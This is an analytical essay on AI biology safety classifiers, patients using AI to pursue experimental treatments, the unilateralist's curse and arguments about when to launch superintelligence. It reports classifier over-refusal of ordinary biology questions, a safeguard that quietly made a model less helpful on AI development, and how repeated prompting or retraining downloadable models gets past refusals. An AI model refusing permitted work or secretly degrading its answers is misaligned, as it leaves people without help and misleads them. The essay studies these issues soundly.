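*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an anonymous tester, looked at eight subjects separately, using 15 multiple-choice questions from each. The questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for testing AI models. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 percent, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

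| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long the body takes to replenish an energy store in muscle after hard exercise.

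The 36 percent figure mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects, and adding more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The tester also expected the classifier to block virology questions, which account for 11 of the 43 blocks. The classifier's 71 percent block rate on ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine (32 of 45 questions) is more informative. The classifier blocked more school biology questions than virology questions, which the tester emphasized, but with 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be due to chance.

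The test has other limits. The tester took the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, and exam questions differ from what patients or researchers ask. The tester also used Claude Code, a programming tool, which returned an error instead of passing the question to Opus. Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, so the result applies only to the version tested. Even so, a classifier that blocks all 15 school biology questions is very unlikely to have a true blocking rate below about 78 percent for similar questions.

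Falling back to Opus 4.8 made little difference to a patient asking about a blood test, which Opus 4.8 could explain well. It could matter a lot to a researcher who used the stronger model for days at a time to design a protein. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of the 14 targets they tried yielded strong candidates for drug design.

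### The complaints

Scientists and AI researchers objected as soon as the model came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who imagined the model's reply to researchers: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Neyshabur added that the model would become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research.

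That second joke was about a different safeguard. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less helpful, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models. After an outcry, the company quickly agreed to show users when this happened. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". The change didn't help biologists, because the biology fallbacks had been visible from the start.

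Other users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. One joked that Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made. Clinicians and patients left less of a public record. But when Anthropic loosened the block, it said people would notice the change in areas such as lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks, so the classifier must have been interrupting many of these conversations.

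On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, and the company restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that the government's concern was cybersecurity rather than biology. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

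### The argument that the risk is overstated

Cremieux published the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, during the withdrawal. It is a guest post by an anonymous biologist. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, sponsored the post, which draws part of its argument from Mechanize's essays.

The biologist worried less about Fable 5's safeguards than about officials making similar blocks compulsory for every new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The biologist feared that officials would take such warnings literally. If the blocks became compulsory, patients could permanently lose help with ordinary health questions, and researchers could lose a tool that might save millions of lives over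 the coming decades.

The essay's main argument against the risk is that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants special restrictions on one technology has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist also expects dangerous abilities to develop gradually, because even a brilliant scientist has to wait for experiments, and this would leave time to respond.

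Slow experiments would hold back people looking for cures as well as attackers. If laboratory work is the real bottleneck, the risk is smaller, but so is the harm done by the block, and a cancer researcher who spends two months with a slightly weaker model has lost little. Gradual progress can also still reach a dangerous level. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, describes tests of skills such as solving problems in laboratory work and writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, even when SecureBio counts refusals against the models. These tests measure what the models can do, but not how many people would use them to cause harm.

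The biologist's objection to secrecy is stronger. Anthropic justified the block with evaluations that the public cannot inspect, so the biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic had made available, and quickly found apparent mistakes. One question asked which human organ some data came from, although the genes were from a mouse. In another, the sample that the answer key listed as contaminated with a certain bacterium seemed to contain a fungus instead.

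These mistakes are embarrassing, but BioMysteryBench measures skill in data analysis, and the tests for weapons risk may be much more careful. The biologist concedes this, and had not checked every complaint. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the most dangerous questions, but it can show them to outside experts. IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio received an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessments, along with 110 pages of other material. Sharing material with outside experts answers the biologist better than asking the public to trust the company.

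The essay also points out that Chinese developers will probably match any American model within a year. If so, the block provides only temporary protection, though even a year could be useful if governments and laboratories used it to prepare.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. People could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, test results and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

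According to IntuitionLabs, the change reduced fallbacks of all kinds by 67 percent on Claude's chat site, 55 percent on the office assistant Cowork, 17 percent on Claude Code and 7 percent on the developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent on every product and nothing else changed, biology had caused about four-fifths of all fallbacks on the chat site (67 ÷ 85 = 0.79) but only about a twelfth on the developer platform (7 ÷ 85 = 0.08). Ordinary users of the chat site probably gained the most.

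Researchers gained much less, because Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and repeated on 27 August that biologists and chemists would have to keep using Opus models for now.

The weaker model used for biology fallbacks had also improved, because Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions directly because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. So even a researcher whose requests Fable 5 still refused was better off than in June.

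### A more precise classifier or a lower threshold

An 85 percent fall in fallbacks could mean that the classifier had become better at recognising harmless requests, which would benefit everyone. It could also mean that Anthropic had started to let more dangerous requests through, which would move some of the risk onto people who never use the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones. The original classifier blocks 90 percent of the harmless requests and misses one dangerous request. Anthropic could then cut the number of blocks by 85 percent in either of two ways:

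| | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90,000 | 99 | 1 |
| More precise classifier | 13,416 | 99 | 1 |
| Same classifier, looser limit | 13,435 | 80 | 20 |

Each change reduces the total number of blocks from 90,099 to 13,515. Users would notice no difference between the two, because dangerous requests are too rare to affect the total much. But the looser limit lets through twenty times as many dangerous requests. Loosening the statistical limit in a drug trial involves the same trade-off.

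Anthropic seems to have both improved its classifier and narrowed its safety margin. It says the classifier is now better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram of the update also shows the limit moving. A narrower margin is reasonable if the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The company says it checked that the new version would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate.

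The most useful missing figure is the share of dangerous requests that each version catches on the same test. Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, so the test would need fixed labels, preferably from outside experts. Otherwise the company could improve its score by reclassifying a topic as harmless. Outsiders would also need to know how well each version detects disguised dangerous requests, and what share of harmless requests the new one still blocks.

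According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2 percent of the hazardous prompts in a SecureBio test. IntuitionLabs does not specify which version SecureBio tested, and a single figure cannot show whether the August update strengthened or weakened the safeguards. At that rate, about one hazardous prompt in 17 got an answer. If attempts were independent, a person who tried 12 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts may attract the company's attention, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a refusal rate for single prompts can make a safeguard look stronger than it is against a persistent attacker.

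### Access for vetted researchers

For professional research, Anthropic chose managed access instead of a looser classifier. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers versions of the Claude models, including Mythos, with fewer restrictions on biology. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In early September it was still by invitation only, but researchers can now apply.

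Rare-disease researchers had another possible way to obtain an exemption from the biology safeguards. On 20 July Anthropic (2026) offered them grants of up to $50,000 in credit to use its models over six months. One part of the scheme was for scientists studying the causes of these diseases, and the other was for young companies developing treatments. Anthropic suggested using Claude to choose starting doses for bespoke therapies, prepare documents for the FDA, or look for common mechanisms that would let one trial cover several treatments. Most grantees would use Opus, but projects likely to trigger the biology classifier "may be eligible for exemptions". The grant rules also require a biosecurity assessment of each application.

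This exemption program is the closest Anthropic came to making an exception for desperate beneficiaries. Applications closed after two weeks, and Anthropic has not published how many exemptions it granted. Much of the work it suggested, such as drafting FDA documents, would hardly need an exemption. Anthropic also noted that manufacturing slots and safety studies account for much of the one to two years between a child's diagnosis and a treatment.

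OpenAI has a similar programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, but reveals less about it. The programme is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

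These rules were in force at the start of December 2026:

| | Who can use it | Treatment of biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying users | Flagged requests go to Opus 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Fewer restrictions |
| OpenAI's special access | Selected institutions with a contract | More detail on dual-use topics, but no help with weapons |

OpenAI's programme description covers its services in general and gives no separate rules for GPT-6.2, its current flagship. GPT-6.2 users without special access presumably get the standard safeguards.

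Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing their scores gives some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. The difference is tiny, but the test covers science in general. The company gives a score only for Mythos, 85.1 percent, on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step towards many drugs. The cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent when Anthropic tested it without safeguards, more than the 79.1 percent Mythos 5.1 had scored two months earlier. Restricting only the top model to vetted users would therefore soon achieve little in this area.

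### How much the complaints mattered

Before anyone complained about the biology block, Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were too broad and said it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. The August update may therefore have been coming even without the complaints. Because of the export controls, the public had used Fable 5 for only about 40 days by then, which is little time to rewrite the rules, consult experts, and retrain and test a classifier.

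Complaints could still have made this work more urgent, and reports of false positives would have helped Anthropic find the classifier's mistakes. But the only clear concession to pressure was the change to the hidden safeguard on AI development. It was a small concession, since Anthropic only had to tell users about something it was already doing. Despite the criticism, the company did not open Fable 5 to everyone for professional biology, where a concession might have increased the danger.

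Anthropic also had commercial reasons to give researchers more access. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic has also started its own drug programmes, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It is therefore looking for drugs itself while deciding which other drug developers may use its most capable model. Whatever its intentions, applicants it turns down will have reason to ask whether safety was the only consideration.

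Organised patients played little visible part. The loudest critics were scientists, AI researchers and paying users, and no patient group seems to have run a campaign like the one for AMT-130. Patients would have found it harder to organise because nobody can name the treatment that a blocked request might have led to, whereas Huntington's families knew which drug they wanted and when the FDA would decide on it.

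The access programmes also favour people who already belong to an institution. Under the FDA's expanded access, a doctor can apply on behalf of one patient. A parent with a child's genome on a laptop has no comparable route to Mythos 5.2 unless a research team takes up the case. Without a team, the parent can use Fable 5.2, but Opus 5 will answer any requests that the classifier flags.

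## Patients and families who act alone with AI

Paul Conyngham is a Sydney entrepreneur who trained as an engineer. When he began looking for a way to treat his dog's cancer, he had ordinary chatbots, some money and a background in data analysis, but no research team. In 2024 vets had diagnosed his rescue dog, Rosie, with mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery, chemotherapy and immunotherapy only slowed it. *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer*, a June 2025 news item from the University of New South Wales, reported that her vets expected her to live another one to six months.

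### Rosie's vaccine

Ma (2026) reports in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed Conyngham to the university's genomics centre. The centre sequenced Rosie's DNA for about $3,000. Conyngham then used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to model a mutated protein that drives this cancer. He found a drug that might block the protein, but the manufacturer refused to supply it for a dog (POZ, 2026).

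So he tried a personalised mRNA vaccine instead. mRNA carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine makes the body's cells briefly produce fragments of the tumour's mutated proteins, which trains the immune system to attack cells that carry them. Several people and AI systems contributed:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting immunotherapy | ChatGPT |
| Sequencing the DNA | University genomics centre |
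| Choosing which mutations to target | Conyngham, with ChatGPT and AlphaFold |
| Designing the final mRNA | Disputed |
| Making the vaccine | University RNA institute |
| Injecting it | Vets at the University of Queensland |

Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, quotes Pall Thordarson, the director of the RNA institute, who credits Conyngham with the design. Conyngham says the chatbot Grok produced the final version. But the oncologist Justin Stebbing, in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society, writes that university researchers reviewed Conyngham's shortlist of targets and designed the mRNA themselves. Roberts also describes Conyngham analysing the mutations with ChatGPT, while Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) credits the genomics centre with that analysis. In all of these accounts,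 AI helped a man with no training in biology bring a laboratory a proposal worth considering, and the laboratory made the vaccine.

That took the laboratory less than two months. Conyngham still needed ethics approval, and he later said "the red tape was actually harder than the vaccine creation". According to gentic.news, he said AI helped him write 100 pages of ethics documents. Eventually the founder of a canine cancer charity told Rachel Allavena, a vet at the University of Queensland, about Rosie. Allavena already had ethics approval to test immunotherapy in dogs. Conyngham drove ten hours for the first injection in December 2025, and Rosie had a booster in February.

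One of Rosie's tumours, the size of a tennis ball, shrank by half, and she was soon chasing rabbits again. Another large tumour did not respond, so Conyngham designed a second vaccine. He has since started a company, Gamgee. Its press release, *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), reports that Rosie went into remission but that the cancer came back after a later operation. The release implies that she has died.

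Nobody can tell how much the vaccine helped, because Rosie was also taking a checkpoint inhibitor, a type of drug that stops tumours from holding back immune cells. Egan Peltan, a biotechnology founder whose criticism appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026), thinks that drug probably explains the improvement. Conyngham replies that a chatbot had also suggested the drug, in which case AI may have helped Rosie even if the vaccine did nothing.

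The vaccine could also have worked even if the AI's choice of targets made no difference. Steven Lin, a cancer specialist quoted by Roberts, has found that even COVID-19 mRNA vaccines can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. Rosie's survival is also weak evidence, because she had already lived for about six months after the vets' estimate when she got her first dose.

Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026) raised the question of why people with cancer could not have the same treatment. Companies were already testing it in people. Peltan objected in March that no personalised cancer vaccine had clearly succeeded in a large trial, but by October one had. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) reported that 82 percent of patients who received Merck and Moderna's vaccine with a checkpoint inhibitor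 were cancer-free two years later. They did better than patients who took the inhibitor alone.

The result makes Conyngham's idea more plausible, but it is weak evidence about Rosie's vaccine. Such vaccines seem to work best at preventing a cancer from returning after surgery, whereas Rosie still had large tumours. The melanoma trial also had a comparison group, which was impossible with one dog. Gamgee is now running studies in dogs, so Conyngham has taken on the usual work of a drug developer.

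### Sid Sijbrandij's cancer care

Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, was a billionaire when doctors found a six-centimetre tumour growing from his spine in November 2022. It was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that is rare in adults. He had surgery, radiation and intensive chemotherapy, but the cancer returned in 2024. In *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care*, Sijbrandij writes that his oncologist had nothing left to recommend and that he did not qualify for any trial.

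He gave up his job as chief executive, recruited doctors and scientists to advise him, and hired someone to run his care full-time. They ran every test they could get. RNA sequencing showed that his tumour made unusually large amounts of a protein called FAP. His team knew of an experimental treatment in Germany that delivers radiation to cells with that protein. After two rounds, the tumour had shrunk by 20 percent and 60 percent of it was dead tissue. Surgeons could then remove most of it.

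Over the same period Sijbrandij took two checkpoint inhibitors, immune cells, a virus that attacks tumours and other treatments. Later he received a personalised mRNA vaccine, which took six months from the first discussion to the injection. By August 2026 he had had no detectable cancer for more than a year. He accepts that nobody can know which treatment was responsible, and he does not call himself cured. He has said that he would rather die from a treatment than from his disease, a preference consistent with the life-years calculation for a patient with little time left.

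AI seems to have played a supporting role. He barely mentions it in his own account, except to suggest that it could make such analysis affordable for other patients. OpenAI, which has a stake in the story, held an event about his use of AI. *Health AI Lessons from an N-of-1 Cancer Journey* (2026), a summary of the event, describes his team using ChatGPT to prepare evidence for discussions with his doctors.

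His money mattered more. The Century of Biology's *Going Founder Mode On Cancer* quotes his estimate that a personalised therapy costs $1 million per person. He had also been the largest investor in a company whose experimental drug he took during his first course of treatment.

The FDA quickly gave permission for Sijbrandij alone to take that drug. Houston Methodist, the hospital that developed his mRNA vaccine, also had the FDA's permission, under compassionate use. Unilateral use means one person or group using a powerful tool without the agreement of a regulator, an institution or the others affected. Sijbrandij and Conyngham each searched for a treatment on their own initiative, but both needed other people's agreement before anyone received a dose.

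### Tools that patients build for themselves

Most patients and relatives use AI for much more ordinary tasks. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes Peter Yang, a former product manager whose mother may have breast cancer for the fourth time. Yang found AI most useful for finding out which department to call and what to put on a referral form, though he had expected it to help mainly with research on the disease.

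Yang published his system for free, as other developers have. OncoTeam explains laboratory results, tracks blood counts and searches for clinical trials. OpenOncology uses a patient's genetic results to rank drugs that might work, then gathers the evidence for an oncologist to check. The FDA has not cleared any of the tools Flinn describes, and their developers generally present them as a way to prepare for talking to a doctor.

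Searching for clinical trials is a good use for such tools, because even experts do it badly, as Jake Seliger found. A bad suggestion also does little harm if the trial's staff check whether the patient qualifies. A ranked list of drugs is riskier because a patient may treat the ranking as evidence that the top drug works.

Patients also use AI to question their doctors' decisions. Joel Granoff had a suspicious prostate scan in 2024, but a biopsy found no cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave his records to ChatGPT, which told him that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. He has since been diagnosed with prostate cancer. The advice seems to have been good, but one case doesn't show how often chatbot advice leads to unnecessary biopsies.

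OpenAI reported in July that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. In a March poll cited by Flinn, about a third of American adults had used AI for health information in the past year, and a fifth of those said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor. These people may get no advice at all without a chatbot.

### The first patient given an AI-designed virus

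On 20 October 2026 the startup Radical Numerics announced that it had treated a patient's bacterial infection with a virus engineered by AI. Doctors have long used phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to treat infections, but finding one that attacks a particular strain can take a lot of work. The company designs them with AI instead.

*Startup Deploys AI-Engineered Virus on Human Patient* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company refused to share clinical information about the patient or the doctors with the New York Times, saying the treatment was proprietary. The Harvard microbiologist Michael Baym told the newspaper that it would be incredible if the treatment worked, but that his "impulse is to be skeptical". Without details of the patient's other treatment, outsiders can't judge whether the phage cleared the infection.

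This was a company working with doctors, not a patient acting alone, but it shows that AI-designed viruses have already reached the clinic. Phages do not infect human cells, so the direct risk to other people is low. But a phage multiplies, whereas the body soon breaks down the mRNA in a vaccine like Rosie's.

### What still stands between a design and a dose

A patient with a promising treatment design still needs sequencing, manufacture, a willing doctor and, for most experimental treatments, an ethics review. AI affects these four requirements to different degrees.

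Sequencing was already cheap, but interpreting the results took a specialist. The head of the genomics centre at first doubted that Conyngham could handle the data, but Conyngham did it with the help of AI. AI can't supply the tumour sample, though, and Sijbrandij had trouble getting his own tissue from the hospital despite his wealth.

Manufacturing has changed least, because someone with the right equipment still has to make the treatment, test it and keep it sterile. Thordarson's laboratory could work fast because the chemistry of mRNA stays the same when the instructions change, which has nothing to do with AI. Rosie's vaccine also looked cheaper than it was because scientists donated their time. Peltan puts the real cost of her treatment at $20,000 to $50,000, and POZ cites an estimate of $100,000 per person for human vaccines.

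Doctors and ethics boards can still refuse, but AI changes what they see. A patient with a well-organised summary of the evidence may get a fairer hearing. But AI can also help a patient present a bad idea just as well, so reviewers learn less about the applicant from a competent-looking application. Boards may also receive many more applications and have less time for each.

Until recently, a lack of expertise stopped almost everyone long before they reached a laboratory or an ethics board. Nobody designed this barrier as a safeguard, but it acted as one, and AI has weakened it more than any other. More people now get past it, so the remaining checks have to screen more of them.

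### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others' caution doesn't keep it secret.

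Such a group can cause harm even if nobody in it is selfish or reckless. Each person estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains some error. If the step is harmful, most people will judge it correctly, but the most overoptimistic person may go ahead and cause the harm even if everyone else holds back.

Suppose that 100 people could each take a harmful step, and that each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding to take it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 87 percent.

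Urgent need raises each person's chance of going ahead. If people's errors follow a bell curve, a 2 percent chance means that only someone who overestimates the step's value by about two standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures the typical error) would think it worthwhile. A person in desperate need has more to gain from the step and may read the evidence more hopefully. If these effects together reduce the error required by one standard deviation, the chance of going ahead rises from 2 to about 15 percent.

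Cheaper tools raise the number of people who could take the step. The table gives the chance that at least one of them does:

| People able to act | 2% chance each | 15% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 30 | 45% | 99% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

AI could also reduce the danger by improving people's judgement. If it halved the typical error, each person's chance of going ahead in the first example would fall from 2 percent to about 0.002 percent, and the chance that any of the 100 did so would be 0.2 percent. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume very large errors are as rare as a bell curve predicts. The improvement also depends on the AI correcting hopeful users, but chatbots tend to agree with them.

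People who consult the same chatbot will also make some of the same mistakes, so their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, where all 100 people make the same decision, there would be a 2 percent chance that everyone went ahead and a 98 percent chance that nobody did. But a determined person can ask several chatbots, as Conyngham did, and act on the most encouraging answer.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by consulting the others or accepting a majority decision. Laboratories and ethics boards impose similar restraint by requiring the most optimistic person to convince somebody else.

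### The case for acting alone

Requiring everyone's agreement leads to the opposite error, since the most cautious institution then decides. Suppose a good treatment needs approval from four institutions, each of which independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing it. The chance that all four approve it is 0.8^4, or 41 percent, so patients lose it more often than not. Seliger lost a possible treatment when a single doctor, worried about his career, backed out.

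People acting alone have also made discoveries. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to test the unpopular theory that it causes stomach disease. His stomach became inflamed, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize for work on the bacterium. In 2020 the Croatian virologist Beata Halassy treated her own recurrent breast cancer with viruses she had prepared in her laboratory. The tumour shrank, and surgeons removed it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that much progress began with people who defied the majority.

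Such experiments are most informative when the result has few other possible explanations. Marshall took only one thing, and doctors examined his stomach before and after. Sijbrandij and Rosie received several treatments at once, so their recoveries are much weaker evidence about any one of them. But Sijbrandij has made his data free for anyone to use (*Sid Sijbrandij's osteosarcoma dataset*, Registry of Open Data on AWS), and researchers can study his tumour without knowing which drug worked. Failed attempts rarely attract reporters, so the famous cases cannot show how often this approach succeeds.

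The best argument for acting alone is that the harm is often limited to the patient. If 100 patients each have a 2 percent chance of wrongly taking a dangerous treatment, on average two will take it and the other 98 will be unaffected. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one patient takes it, but this matters far less here than it would for something that can spread, because then one mistake can harm everybody.

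A person's right to take risks with their own body does not extend to endangering others. Marshall's experiment on himself came close to that limit, since his wife worried that the family would catch the infection. Parents who treat a child also take a risk on someone else's behalf, and KJ Muldoon's gene-editing treatment went to the FDA before his first dose. Someone who uses AI to design a virus that could infect other people cannot appeal to a right over their own body, however urgent their need, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

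### Models that anyone can download

ChatGPT runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can put a safety classifier in front of it, notice a user who keeps asking for dangerous help, and fix a mistake for everyone at once. An openly downloadable model is a set of files that people can copy and run on their own machines. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or recall the copies. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user in June 2026.

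Patients have good reasons to want such models. With them, patients can keep their medical records at home, and no company can suddenly block their questions about biology. Many patient-built tools depend on free sharing, and AlphaFold 2, the version that gentic.news says Conyngham used, is free to download.

One developer can also decide for everyone by publishing a model. If ten developers have models with the same dangerous skill, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly releasing its model for download, there is an 18 percent chance that the skill becomes available to all. If each developer's chance is 15 percent, perhaps because of commercial pressure, the overall chance is 80 percent.

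This changes fairly little for a treatment like Rosie's, because a laboratory still has to make it and a vet or doctor still has to give it. But in dangerous biology, a company's refusal to answer protects the public only until a comparable model is free to download. After that, protection depends more on checks on physical materials, such as DNA manufacturers screening their orders.

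## The argument that deaths from delay justify faster AI

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, then delaying it to make it safer also leads to deaths, and some people conclude that developers should move faster.

This argument attracted attention in 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. One Twitter user replied that people with a terminal illness could not wait for a moratorium. A writer who favoured slowing down took up this objection in an essay on the costs of caution, suggesting that AI able to do a scientist's job might give the world hundreds of millions of medical researchers instead of tens of thousands. Cures otherwise expected around 2200 could then arrive within years. The writer's grandparents were in their nineties,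 and faster AI might have been their best chance of living much longer. The writer still wanted to slow down, because a catastrophe could be impossible to recover from. One reader who had thought about the question while their wife was dying agreed.

Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, weighed the same deaths and reached a conclusion much closer to the Twitter user's. This shocked some readers, because he had done much to make human extinction from AI a serious subject.

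### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient today, but the risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates for as long as the patient puts it off. Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes.

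The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Its simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that if the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, so someone who always faced that risk would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

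Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability *x*. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the dying patient's life-years calculation, applied to everyone at once. The break-even risk is as high as 97 percent almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

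Bostrom does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable. In reply to critics, he said the calculation shows only when life expectancy would rise, and he writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the paper's wording makes it easy to think he does call such a risk acceptable. He writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and one table lists levels of "acceptable AI-risk". In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusion whenever anyone objects to it, while policymakers may still act on it.

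### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of this work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining catastrophe risk, while people go on dying of other causes. Without discounting (counting later years of life for less), waiting is better roughly as long as each year of safety work cuts the catastrophe risk by more than the yearly chance of dying. The delay does slightly less harm than this comparison implies, because some people who die during it would have died in a failed launch anyway.

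At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Some patients face a yearly risk of 50 percent. Suppose the catastrophe risk is 20 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The last three columns give a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

| Launch | Catastrophe risk | World average (0.75% a year) | Bostrom's assumption (2.5% a year) | Very ill patient (50% a year) |
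|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After 1 year | 18% | 81% | 80% | 41% |
| After 5 years | 12% | 85% | 78% | 3% |
| After 10 years | 7% | 86% | 72% | 0.1% |
| After 20 years | 2% | 84% | 59% | Almost 0% |

For the average person in the world, the best launch date is about 11 years away. A patient with a 50 percent chance of dying within a year should want the launch today, because waiting a year would make it only two percentage points safer. The patient would gain from waiting a year only if the catastrophe risk exceeded 90 percent. So a dying person and a healthy one can agree on how dangerous the AI is and still want launch dates a decade apart.

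The 2.5 percent annual death rate in Bostrom's model is more than three times the real rate. He assumes that everyone's risk of death stays constant until launch, and a constant risk has to be 1 in 40 a year to leave people an average of 40 years. But most people's risk is low for decades and then climbs steeply. The model therefore overstates deaths in the early years, which makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. In this example, it puts the best launch date about eight months away instead of 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long because the people now alive would be older by then, but the difference is still large.

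The model's exact formula for the best waiting time is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the catastrophe risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

With a starting risk of 50 percent and Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives a wait of about nine years if safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, and less than two years if it removes 90 percent. If it removes only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves too little, so the formula gives an immediate launch, with an even chance that everyone dies. One critic called accepting that chance absurd for anyone who thinks a superintelligence could probably revive people from preserved brains, since deaths during the wait might not be permanent.

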